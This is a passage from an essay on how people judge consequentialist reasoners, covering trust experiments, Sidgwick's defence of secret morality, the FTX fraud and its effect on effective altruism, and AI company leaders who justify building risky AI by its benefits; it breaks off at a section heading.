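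Bostrom's calculation sets lives against lives, so it is closer to a tragic trade-off. But it weighs people who could die tomorrow against people who may never be born. It also seems to imply that letting a million people die would be well worth a reduction in risk too slight to detect. Bostrom's claim is about how much good prevention would do, not whom it is permissible to harm, so someone could accept it and still rule out all harm. A listener who hears only the arithmetic cannot tell whether the speaker rules out such harm.

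### Making a price easier to accept

Viscusi's follow-up gives the most direct evidence that a better explanation can make people less inclined to punish a company for such an analysis. One group read that similar analyses had led the company to strengthen its cars' doors and improve their stability, and that it had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. In this group, 76% still supported punitive damages, but that was the lowest share in either study, and the median award was no higher than for the company that had done no analysis. Telling people that the company had never used its analysis didn't help.

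Refusals to put a price on something can also be less firm than they sound. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, studied people who said that no economic gain could justify acts such as clear-cutting old-growth forest. Asking them to think of counterexamples had some effect on these views, which suggests that some people state an absolute rule before considering what they would give up by keeping it.

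Tetlock and colleagues' results suggest that a decision-maker could also name the lives the money would otherwise save. If Robert's $1 million would buy equipment that saves other children, he can truthfully describe his choice as one between patients. That this would help is a guess, because nobody in the experiment read the same decision described both ways. It also wouldn't work for a company whose savings went to shareholders.

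A successful explanation may improve people's opinion of a decision more than their opinion of the person who made it. In a study by Uhlmann and colleagues, participants praised a hospital administrator's decision but thought less of the administrator.

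## Showing reluctance and concealing one's reasons

Someone whose choice people accept but whose character they doubt might try to regain their trust by showing how painful the choice was. Everett and colleagues tested this in one of their 2016 experiments, in which 292 people played a trust game with a stranger who had answered the footbridge dilemma. The stranger would either push the man or refuse to, and had found the decision either "very easy" or "very difficult".

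The researchers reasoned that someone who easily approves of the push seems to feel no horror of killing, while someone who finds it very difficult to approve seems to feel the same horror as a person who refuses, but to have overridden it. If people trust refusers because of that horror, they should also think better of a reluctant consequentialist.

Participants rated the stranger who would push as more moral if that stranger had found the decision difficult (*d* = 0.55). They also rated the stranger as more trustworthy, but not significantly so (*d* = 0.31), and with about 70 people in each group the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting an effect of that size. Participants sent more money to strangers who refused to push (*d* = 0.31), and the gap was not significantly smaller when the stranger who would push had found the decision difficult. When they ranked four possible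 partners, however, their preference for those who refused was weaker if the consequentialist had found the decision difficult.

Saying that the decision was difficult therefore improved people's opinion of the consequentialist's character, but there is no good evidence that it made them more willing to risk money. Participants may well conclude that the stranger has normal feelings and still notice that those feelings did not prevent the push.

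### Quick decisions and broken hearts

People can also infer reluctance from how long someone takes to decide. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, told 119 people about Justin and Nate, who each found a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decided quickly what to do, and Nate only after long thought. Participants thought better of Justin than of Nate when both men handed in the wallets, and worse of him when both kept the money.

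In a second experiment, 553 students read about Pamela, a struggling mother whose rich employer offered to triple her salary if she let him adopt her son. She had reason to suspect his intentions. Students thought worse of her if she accepted after three seconds than if she accepted after three days. If she refused, a quick answer made her look slightly better, but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

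Critcher and colleagues compare such decisions to a tug-of-war, which ends quickly if one side is much stronger. Students who read that Pamela gave up her son within seconds rated her desire for money 3.3 points higher on a 7-point scale than her desire to protect her children. When she took three days, the gap was 1.7 points.

This suggests that hesitation helps people whose choice the audience thinks is wrong and hurts those whose choice it thinks is right. Since most people reject the push, a consequentialist should gain from hesitating, as in the 2016 experiment. Refusers in that experiment scored slightly lower if they had found the decision difficult, though not significantly. But the wallet case is a choice between honesty and greed, while the footbridge case is a choice between saving five people and not killing one. An audience that favours a sacrifice might still want to see that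 the decision was painful, and Tetlock and colleagues found less outrage at a slow decision when someone would die either way.

Rom tested a more emotional appeal on 401 Americans, who read that Brad, the student in the earlier experiments, had either accepted or rejected killing the crying baby and had explained his choice either emotionally or logically. In one version, Brad accepted the killing as the only logical thing to do but added that it would "break my heart". In another, he mentioned only the logic.

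Averaged over both choices, an emotional explanation raised Brad's warmth rating from 4.78 to 5.05 out of 7 and lowered his competence rating from 5.01 to 4.74. Accepting the killing had lowered his warmth rating by 1.17 points, so the emotional explanation made up for less than a quarter of that loss.

### Giving the answer an audience wants

If a few words can change an impression, people may choose their words to do so. Rom published seven experiments on this with Paul Conway in 2018, in *The strategic moral self*. Brad's explanations come from the last one. In the first, 200 Americans either judged Brad by his answer to the crying-baby dilemma or answered it themselves. Of those who answered, some rated their own warmth and competence, and others predicted how a stranger would rate them.

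People rated themselves about equally warm whether they accepted or rejected the killing, but they expected strangers' ratings to depend on their answer. Those who rejected it predicted a warmth rating of 5.16, and those who accepted it predicted 3.36. Participants who judged Brad rated him 5.00 when he rejected the killing and 4.03 when he accepted it. People who accepted the killing therefore knew that they would look cold, and may have overestimated how cold. In another experiment, some participants imagined that a stranger had mistakenly heard the opposite of their real answer. Their predictions reversed, so participants were basing them on what the stranger had heard rather than on what they themselves were like.

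Three further experiments tested whether people use this knowledge. In the most informative one, 200 Americans imagined an interview for a scholarship they badly wanted. Some read that the foundation wanted skilled, ambitious thinkers, and others read that it wanted good-natured, helpful listeners. The interviewers then asked about a vaccine that would kill some people and save many more. Participants gave three ratings of how acceptable the harm was, on a scale from 1 to 7: the rating they thought the interviewers would want to hear, their private opinion, and the rating they would give the interviewers.

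| What the foundation valued | Answer it seemed to want | Private answer | Answer at the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill and ambition | 5.64 | 5.16 | 5.40 |
| Good nature and helpfulness | 4.60 | 5.28 | 4.37 |

The private answers hardly differed, but the answers for the interviewers differed by a full point. Participants understated their approval of the harm by about 0.9 points for the foundation that valued kindness, and exaggerated it by only about 0.2 for the one that valued skill.

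No one in this experiment faced a real interviewer. Participants also gave all three answers one after another, so they could easily see what the researchers were comparing. The experiment shows that people know how to adjust a moral answer and expect they would do so, which is weaker evidence than observing them do it.

### When anyone can claim to be torn

People can easily call a decision "very difficult" without having struggled over it. Suppose that of every 100 people who would push the man, 50 are truly torn and 50 feel nothing. If all the torn people say they struggled and only five of the others do, a listener can be about 91% sure that a speaker who claims to have struggled really did. If 45 of the others say so too, the listener can be only about 53% sure, barely above the 50% they started with. A politician with a speechwriter is probably closer to the second case than the stranger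 in the 2016 experiment was, so a public figure may gain even less from showing reluctance than the modest benefit found there.

Claims that are easy to make can stay informative if people punish those who make them falsely. *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* explains blaming hypocrites as a way to keep moral signals reliable. Jillian Jordan, who also led the research on uncalculating cooperation, had proposed with colleagues in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that people dislike hypocrites because, by condemning a misdeed, hypocrites falsely imply that they do not commit it.

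The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five studies. In the first, 619 people read about misdeeds such as cheating in an exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the misdeed, but only if they did not know how that character behaved. Condemning a misdeed improved a character's reputation more than denying having done it, but also did more damage if the character was guilty. Participants had a lower opinion of someone who downloaded music illegally and condemned the practice than of someone who did it and denied it.

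The best evidence for the theory comes from "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and said nothing about it. The admission helped only if it corrected the false impression. Admitting to a different, equally serious misdeed did not help.

By this reasoning, a consequentialist who says "I would hate to do it, and in an extreme case I would" misleads nobody if both halves are true. One who denounces all such sacrifices in public but defends them among friends sends the kind of false signal that people resent. Apparent competence may increase that resentment. People who accept sacrifices tend to look competent, and Dong (2021) found that people judge hypocrisy more severely in competent people because it looks more deliberate and self-interested.

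### The price of admitting exceptions

People can judge candour even more harshly than hypocrisy. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 people. In the first, 1,021 participants read an interview with a political candidate from their own party, who said either that lying is never acceptable for a politician or that it sometimes is. They then learned that he had lied about where his campaign money came from.

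Participants thought the candidate who had ruled out lying was the bigger hypocrite, but they also thought he was more moral (*d* = 0.49) and were more willing to vote for him. Huppert and colleagues' explanation is that, even after the lie, participants thought he was more committed to honesty and more likely to be honest in future. In a statistical analysis, this expectation of honesty affected his moral rating over four times as much as the perceived hypocrisy did.

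The belief that lying is always wrong does not explain this result. In a separate sample of 154 people, only 10% privately held that view, though 29% would take it in public to gain trust. In two later studies, even participants who thought lying was sometimes acceptable thought worse of a speaker who said so. A consequentialist who openly allows for justified lies can therefore expect to lose trust even among people who privately agree, which is a reason to keep quiet.

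### Sidgwick's secret morality

Some utilitarians have concluded that keeping quiet can be right. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick began with cases where an exception to a moral rule needs no secrecy. One is a voter's lie when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. If the lie is justified for him, it is justified for every voter, and a utilitarian would be glad if everyone adopted the more detailed rule that people may lie about their votes.

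Other exceptions do good only while they are rare. Sidgwick thought that a few people might do good by breaking a rule that almost everyone else should keep, just as a single traveller can cross a bridge that a marching army might break. There may also be exceptions that only people of unusual intellect or character can handle safely. Whether such people should make these exceptions depends on who might copy them, which depends on who finds out. It can therefore be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others.

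Sidgwick concluded that if most people would misuse the idea that secrecy can make an act right, then "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric", meaning reserved for a few. He added that the cases must be rare, that hiding what one does usually damages one's own habits of truthfulness, and that people's aversion to lying would fade once they all accepted it as legitimate. He thought the problem would disappear in a society of enlightened utilitarians.

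De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick. The paper's Polish version, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), illustrates his claims with four cases:

- Campaigners ask the public to give 10% of their income to the poor, because asking for more would put people off. They believe that they themselves should give much more, and would say so to a friend who could live up to it.
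- An officer teaches a small, carefully chosen unit how to break terrorists psychologically, and orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely.
- A general quietly spares a deserter who has two small children. If other soldiers knew, more of them would desert.
- A surgeon operating on a patient's brain could let him die without arousing suspicion and use his organs to save four others.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that the surgeon should kill the patient if nobody could ever find out and success would not tempt the surgeon to try again. Real surgeons can't know that both conditions hold. Patients who learned that doctors might kill them to help others would stop trusting doctors and avoid hospitals, and their health would suffer. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore think it is probably best to tell doctors, even in private, that they must never consider killing a patient who wants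 to live.

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor. As Williams describes it, an elite rules by a theory that it hides from the people it governs, and decides which moral beliefs they should hold. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that paternalism and duplicity are not always wrong. They argue, for example, that telling a select unit one thing and ordinary soldiers another may prevent a great deal of torture.

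Critics also disagree about why the secrecy is objectionable. Hooker, in *Publicity in morality* (2010), defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for everyone to know and teach, so that people can use them to justify their conduct to one another. Cholbi, in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (2020), notes that consequentialists can call this requirement question-begging, because it exempts publicising a theory from being judged by its results. Cholbi's own objection is that a moral theory assigns people burdens, and whether a burden is justified depends partly on how it looks to the person bearing it. A theory can't justify a burden to someone it is hidden from, such as the surgeon's patient, who bears the whole burden.

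### If the secret gets out

People can have reason to distrust a surgeon whether or not Williams or Cholbi is right. Even if killing a patient would be justified, someone choosing a surgeon wants to know whether this one would do it. A surgeon who rejects such killings and one who accepts them but follows de Lazari-Radek and Singer's advice will both say that doctors must never kill their patients, so a patient who has read the paper learns little from the assurance.

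Peter Singer has faced this difficulty himself. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan noted that Singer now promotes a rough target of giving 10% of income, far less than he once demanded, and suspected him of hiding what utilitarianism requires. Caplan then learned of the 2010 paper, in which Singer defended secrecy, and thought it strongly confirmed his suspicion. Singer may well have chosen the lower target because it raises more money, which he could say openly. But because he has defended secrecy in print, he can't easily prove that he isn't practising it. Sam Bankman-Fried's remarks about appearing ethical, published after his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, raised similar doubts about his earlier statements.

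How much a consequentialist risks by concealment depends on the chance of discovery and on what discovery does to trust. In the first paid footbridge experiment, participants sent 59% of their money to a stranger who refused to push and 40% to one who would push. Suppose a consequentialist who pretends to be a refuser also receives 59%, but only 20% if the pretence comes out. The 20% is invented for illustration. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the pretender can expect

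(1 − *p*) × 59 + *p* × 20,

which is more than 40 as long as *p* is below 19/39, or about 49%. If people send nothing to an exposed pretender, the limit falls to 19/59, or about 32%.

| Chance of discovery | Average sent if exposure leaves 20% | Average sent if exposure leaves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57.1% | 56.1% |
| 25% | 49.3% | 44.3% |
| 50% | 39.5% | 29.5% |
| 75% | 29.8% | 14.8% |

Concealment can therefore be worthwhile in a single short encounter, even when discovery is fairly likely. It is much riskier over a career. If the chance of discovery is 5% a year, the cumulative chance passes 49% in the fourteenth year. The pretender enjoys extra trust until discovered, but may lose it when it matters most. Sharing the secret is riskier still. If twenty colleagues each have an independent 5% chance of giving it away, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

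Huppert and colleagues found that the candidate who had ruled out lying still did better, even after his lie came out, than the one who had admitted exceptions. This seems to favour concealment. If exposure always left people more trusted than candour would have, concealing one's reasons would be the better strategy however likely discovery was. But participants could treat the candidate's lie as a lapse by someone who still believed in honesty. They could not excuse someone exposed as believing in justified deception that way, and the discovery would destroy the expectation of future honesty that protected the candidate. None of the six studies tested that kind of exposure, so how much worse it would be is a guess.

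Concealment also harms people who have nothing to hide. Imagine 100 speakers, of whom 70 would truly refuse to push and 30 would push but claim that they would refuse. An audience that knows these proportions, but can't tell who is who, has reason to send each of them

0.7 × 59 + 0.3 × 40 = 53.3%.

The sincere refusers lose almost six percentage points because of the pretenders, even though nobody has exposed the pretenders. A consequentialist deciding whether to pretend should also count this loss, which is easy to overlook because it falls on strangers.

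### Adopting rules without hiding why

Cholbi distinguishes indirect theories from esoteric ones. An indirect theory, much like Railton's, lets people decide by something simpler than its standard of rightness, but anyone may know that standard and the reasons for the rules. If a theory is esoteric, some people ought not to believe in its standard at all.

A surgeon might rule out killing patients in the belief that hospitals save the most lives when doctors never kill them. This surgeon can explain all of this reasoning to a patient without weakening the reassurance, whereas the surgeon in de Lazari-Radek and Singer's example can reassure the patient only by leaving something out. A listener who suspects concealment could therefore ask whether a promise would still be reassuring if everyone knew all the reasons behind it.

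The patient may still worry, as Linda might about Juan, that someone who adopted a rule for its good results will break it when doing so would do more good. The two surgeons also sound alike at first, because both say they would never kill a patient. Keeping a rule when it requires a visible sacrifice is better evidence of commitment than stating it, though someone concealing their reasons and willing to wait might make the same sacrifice if enough trust were at stake later.

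People who sincerely keep a rule but would allow rare exceptions also have to decide how to describe their position. Huppert and colleagues found that speakers who called lying "rarely" acceptable lost less trust than those who called it "sometimes" acceptable, because listeners still expected them to be honest. Rarity may help less when the exception is killing, since it did not significantly increase trust in Myers and Everett's adviser.

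## Public trust in effective altruism and AI safety after FTX

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Most lean towards consequentialism in the movement's own surveys, though they don't have to be utilitarians. Many early members gave to charities that prevent malaria or treat parasitic worms. A growing number came to think that future AI systems might kill everyone, and the movement's donors paid for much of the early research on preventing this. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, financed.

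By 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried seemed likely to rival them. He had made billions from cryptocurrency and FTX, the exchange he founded, and said he would give most of it away. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the movement, described him as the biggest source of money committed to effective altruist projects and longtermist ones, which aim to improve the distant future. AI was among the priorities of his FTX Future Fund. White reports in *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* that his trading firm, Alameda Research, also invested $500 million in the AI company Anthropic.

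FTX collapsed in November 2022. According to *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2024), FTX had told customers that their deposits belonged to them and that it would not lend them out. Meanwhile, co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried had a colleague alter the exchange's code so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited amounts, and he spent customers' money on property, investments, political donations and gifts to charity. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) reports that customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

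### Double or nothing

Ten months before FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was "a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian". He also felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about welfare, which means valuing a gamble only by its average result.

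Cowen then offered him a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked if he would keep playing, double or nothing. After *n* rounds, the chance that anything is left is 0.51ⁿ, but the average number of Earths is

(0.51 × 2)ⁿ = 1.02ⁿ.

After ten rounds, the chance that anyone survives is about one in 840. If they do, there are 1,024 Earths, so the average outcome is about 1.22 Earths, more than the one the player started with. A risk-neutral player therefore never has a reason to stop, although the chance of survival keeps shrinking towards zero.

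Bankman-Fried did not turn the game down, but he asked whether two Earths would be worth twice as much as one and how anyone could know the odds. When Cowen objected that repeated play would wipe everyone out, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". His caveats did not address the people who would disappear or whether they had agreed to the bet.

People who worry about what a partner might do with their savings have an obvious reason to care whether he would stake the world on a coin flip with slightly favourable odds. Consequentialism doesn't require accepting such a bet, though, because a consequentialist can give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes. The bet also differs from a sacrificial dilemma, since nobody dies as the means of saving anyone else.

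### What the court heard

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and dated Bankman-Fried, testified against him in October 2023. She said he called himself a utilitarian and thought the usual utilitarian justifications "didn't work" for rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like 'don't lie'*. If her account is right, he rejected the kind of theory Railton and Hooker defend, in which a consequentialist has good reason to live by rules. Ellison thought his view had made her "more willing to do things like lie or steal over time", as Katersky (2023) reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says*.

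Ellison had admitted her own part in the fraud and had a reason to shift the blame. Still, her account of Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk resembles what he had told Cowen in public. She recalled him saying he would flip a coin if losing would destroy the world and winning would make it twice as good.

Bankman-Fried's lawyer, Marc Mukasey, tried to use his client's consequentialist reasoning in his defence. According to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024), Mukasey told the court that Bankman-Fried made decisions not with "malice in his heart" but with "math in his head". The prosecutor, Nicolas Roos, replied that this meant if Bankman-Fried thought "the mathematics would justify it, he would do it again".

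Roos's reply resembles Hoffman and colleagues' explanation of why people avoid partners who calculate. The lawyer had argued for leniency because his client lacked malice, but a lack of malice gave the court no assurance that the client would resist the next large temptation.

Judge Kaplan shared the prosecutor's concern and called Bankman-Fried a man "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life", according to Blockworks' *SBF's ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence*. Fortune (2024) reports that Kaplan saw a risk, and "not a trivial risk", that Bankman-Fried would do something very bad in future. Cowen (2024) later posted the judge's remark beside his own interview, under the title *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*.

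But Kaplan described a calculation that a purely selfish thief could make, not a utilitarian one. According to Guzmán's *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years*, the judge said that Bankman-Fried had weighed the downside of getting caught, discounted by its probability, against the gain from getting away with it. Kaplan also rejected the claim that Bankman-Fried had acted from altruism, and thought he had wanted political power. He found that Bankman-Fried had lied under oath at least three times and had shown little remorse. These findings would have counted against any defendant, so the length of the sentence does not show how much the judge objected to consequentialism.

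A federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction on 12 June 2026. He had wanted to argue at trial that his investments were sound and that customers would get their money back. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the judges held that he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". Some of the investments did pay off, and the Anthropic stake helped repay customers, as White notes in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*, but the court considered this irrelevant to whether he had committed fraud.

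In September 2026, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to review his fraud conviction, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. The conviction and sentence still stand.

### Cause, excuse or neither

People have drawn three conclusions about the role of consequentialism in the fraud. One is that consequentialism caused the fraud, because Bankman-Fried took the money expecting to do more good with it than its owners would. Prosecutors gave this view some support in their memorandum, where they attributed to him "a callous belief that he could put their money to better use". Risk neutrality would also explain why a high chance of ruin did not deter him.

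Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud at FTX was a terrible choice even by utilitarian standards, because it cost many people their savings and damaged the causes he claimed to care about. He calculated badly, and consequentialists themselves cite that danger as one of the main reasons to follow rules. Someone who stands to gain from a conclusion is poorly placed to estimate the odds that he is wrong. Bankman-Fried's mistakes may therefore be evidence against using consequentialism to make decisions, even if they are no evidence against it as an account of what makes actions right.

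Another conclusion is that Bankman-Fried wanted wealth and influence, and used utilitarianism to excuse what he did to get them. The same memorandum describes a life of "greed and hubris" and "ambition and rationalization". He bought luxury property, put his company's name on a basketball arena and, according to Fortune (2023), gave himself a 5% chance of becoming president. According to the Associated Press, Ellison blamed him in her testimony for "creating justifications" for things she knew to be wrong.

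Even if Bankman-Fried's consequentialist arguments were an excuse, they may also have helped cause the fraud. If Ellison is right that they gradually made her more willing to lie, he might have had to find a less scrupulous colleague without them.

The remaining possibility is that Sam Bankman-Fried's moral theory played no part in the fraud, since many people commit fraud without one. William MacAskill, the philosopher who helped found effective altruism, argued in 2024 that the fraud did not look like the result of careful calculation. He cited the Harvard professor Eugene Soltes, who had interviewed executives convicted of white-collar crimes and found that they had seldom weighed the costs and benefits beforehand.

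In messages days after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried whether the "ethics stuff" had been "mostly a front". He answered "Yeah", then added that this wasn't all of it, "but it's a lot", according to Futurism. He also described a "dumb game" in which people say "all the right shibboleths and everyone likes us". If the front was his concern for other people, he was never much of a utilitarian. If it was his professed respect for ordinary moral rules, he may have been a sincere utilitarian who hid his views, as Sidgwick thought could sometimes be right. He had just lost almost everything and had reason to posture, so his messages aren't enough to tell which is true.

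On this evidence, consequentialist arguments probably made it easier for at least one senior executive to go along with the fraud. Nobody can tell from a single case whether the fraud would have happened without those arguments. If sincere belief caused it, other sincere believers deserve suspicion, but if the belief was an excuse, the suspicion belongs on ambitious people who can use a flexible doctrine to justify what they already want. A customer who can't tell the two groups apart has reason to avoid both.

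### How the movement replied

MacAskill had encouraged Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn money to give away, and had advised the Future Fund. On 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote on Twitter that effective altruists had for years stressed honesty, integrity and respect for common-sense moral constraints. He wrote that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he must have thought himself above these principles. MacAskill referred readers to earlier books and essays, including his own, that had rejected doing harm for the greater good.

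Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had published one such warning two months before the collapse, in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022). He argued that trying to maximise anything is dangerous when people are deeply unsure what they should maximise. He thought the movement was tolerable largely because most members moderated its central idea with other values and ordinary decency. After the collapse, he wrote that he disliked ends-justify-the-means reasoning and that his version of effective altruism included being a good citizen.

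Karnofsky's earlier essay is better evidence of his views than anything he or MacAskill wrote in November, because he was not responding to a scandal when he published it. But the essay is not entirely reassuring, because Karnofsky concedes in it that the movement's central idea becomes dangerous when someone takes it literally, and Bankman-Fried had told Cowen in public how literally he took it.

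Both men also described the movement's teachings, but critics could point to the people it had admired. 80,000 Hours had presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example of an ambitious career, and withdrew that endorsement within a week of the bankruptcy. If his remarks about ethics had been a front, listeners had some reason to wonder whether other members' similar remarks were sincere. Honest members are then trusted less because of pretenders, as sincere refusers are in a trust game.

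### How many people noticed

Most Americans had not heard of effective altruism when FTX failed, so they had no opinion of it to revise. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* (2022), published before the collapse, reports a survey of 6,130 US adults by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement. Because people often claim to recognise terms they don't know, the researchers also checked whether those who said they had heard of effective altruism could explain it. They estimated that 6.7% of adults had heard of it by a lenient standard, and 2.6% by a strict one.

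News of the fraud may have introduced many more people to effective altruism, but a survey from before the collapse can't show how many. It would also be hard to measure the damage among these people by asking whether their opinion had changed, because someone who first heard of the movement in a report about stolen deposits may have thought badly of it from the start.

Rethink Priorities surveyed members of the effective altruism community in December 2022, about a month after FTX collapsed, and estimated that their satisfaction with the community had dropped by between half a point and one point on a 10-point scale. Over 30% reported having substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures. Most still trusted its organisations, and members still felt positive about effective altruism overall, at about 7.5 out of 10.

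These figures may understate the loss, because people who had left in disgust were less likely to answer a survey of members. When Rethink Priorities asked about dissatisfaction again a year later, members complained about scandals and leadership, but also about which causes the movement favoured. By then, the movement had been through controversies unrelated to FTX.

Most members of the effective altruism movement lean consequentialist themselves, so it is unlikely that many lost trust in their leaders because they discovered that the leaders reasoned that way. They had more reason to ask why the leaders had vouched for Bankman-Fried and whether anyone had ignored warnings about him. Even a committed utilitarian could conclude that the leaders were poor judges of character.

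### Worry about AI kept growing

Public concern about AI rose even as the movement's reputation fell. In December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, 38% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, about the same share as a year earlier. By August 2023, the share was 52%.

In October 2026, AP-NORC reported that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

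The Quinnipiac question is closer than the AP-NORC one to what effective altruists had been warning about, but it doesn't show how likely people think the danger is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned. And someone worried about jobs or schools may tell AP-NORC that AI is moving too fast without thinking about extinction at all.

Concern about AI grew while the movement's standing fell. The simplest explanation is that few people had learned about AI from effective altruists. If 6.7% of adults knew of the movement and half of them stopped worrying about AI because of FTX, national concern would fall by at most 3.4 percentage points, much less than the 14-point rise that Pew recorded. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and over the next few months millions of people saw for themselves what AI could do.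 Prominent researchers and company executives also began to warn that AI could cause human extinction.

People can also accept a warning without trusting whoever gave it first. If a neighbour you dislike tells you your roof is on fire, you will look up. You need to trust him only if you can't see the roof, or if he wants your keys so that he can deal with the fire. People who worry about AI may likewise refuse to let effective altruists decide what to do about it, and neither the AP-NORC nor the Quinnipiac question covers whom they would trust with that decision.

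A small group's loss of standing can matter a great deal if the few people who noticed are influential. Legislators, journalists, donors and promising graduates were more likely than most people to know of effective altruism, and a legislator who associates AI safety with FTX may decline a meeting they would have accepted a year earlier. National polls can't detect this, because a sample of a thousand adults will usually include no legislators.

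### Fraud and reasoning arrived together

None of these surveys can show how much trust the movement lost because of consequentialist reasoning. People learned from the same news stories that Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian, had stolen billions, dealt in cryptocurrency and had bought political influence. Any of these could have lowered someone's opinion of effective altruism, and the theft alone would have been enough for most people.

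Surveys from before and after the collapse compare public trust when a consequentialist donor seemed honest with trust after he was exposed as a thief. To find out how much his reasoning contributed to any loss of trust, researchers would also need a case where the thief reasoned differently, such as a cryptocurrency founder who stole as much and gave it to his church because he believed that God commanded charity. If public trust in his fellow churchgoers fell as much as trust in effective altruists did, the theft would explain the damage. If trust in effective altruists fell more, that would suggest that people connected the fraud with their ideas.

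An experiment could test this by randomly varying both the donor's reasons and whether he turned out to be a thief, then asking participants how much they would trust another member of his group. The versions with an honest donor would show whether people distrust the reasoning even when there is no theft.

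## Trust in AI company leaders who justify risk by its benefits

Leaders of several AI companies say the technology they are building could be catastrophic, but that they should build it anyway. They argue that someone will build powerful AI regardless, so the world is safer if careful people are in the lead. Sam Altman made an early version of this argument in a 2015 email to Elon Musk, which became public in a lawsuit between them. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The two men and several others founded OpenAI that year.

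Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded a rival, Anthropic, which he runs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a careful company can lower the risk from the whole industry, because competitors copy its safety methods and have to match its practices to attract staff. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. But he admits that a company has more of this influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

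Suppose the chance of disaster is *o* if a less careful company leads and *c* if the careful one does, and the careful company has a chance *s* of leading. Its example lowers the risk by *b*, and the extra speed raises it by *a*. The careful company makes the world safer only if

*s*(*o* − *c*) + *b* > *a*.

If *o* is 10%, *c* is 6%, *s* is 0.4 and *b* is half a percentage point, the left side comes to 2.1 points. If the company's presence speeds up the race enough to add 3 points of risk, the world would be safer without it. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. An outsider who accepts the logic still has to rely on the company's own estimates of how careful it is and how much it speeds up its rivals.

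### How far this resembles a sacrifice

Leaders who make this argument accept a risk of harm to people who haven't agreed to it, in return for a lower total risk and benefits such as new medicines. The risk may be large. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with a departing colleague that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%.

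Even so, the choice differs from the footbridge case because the harm is uncertain and nobody can name the victims in advance. If the argument is right, the choice also makes people safer on average, whereas the man on the bridge would have been safe if nobody had pushed him. However, one company's model may harm different people than a rival's would have, so some victims could truthfully say that the careful company made them worse off.

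AI company leaders also profit from the risk they justify, unlike someone who pushes the man in the trolley problem. In this respect they are more like Nora in Hoffman and colleagues' model, whose envelope contains a gain for herself. And their companies are helping to create the danger they describe, whereas the trolley is already rolling when the bystander arrives.

Bernard Williams described a closer parallel in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare, can take a job researching it. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more eagerly. Williams thought utilitarians would be too quick to tell George to take the job, as if his convictions hardly counted. Someone deciding whether to trust George might also wonder whether he would still oppose such weapons after ten years of being paid to research them.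 The cases differ in that George does good by working slowly, which a company can't do while staying at the front of a race.

None of the trust experiments tested this argument. Even the mayors in the 22-country study, who came closest to real leaders, had nothing to gain from the policies they defended.

### What people tell pollsters

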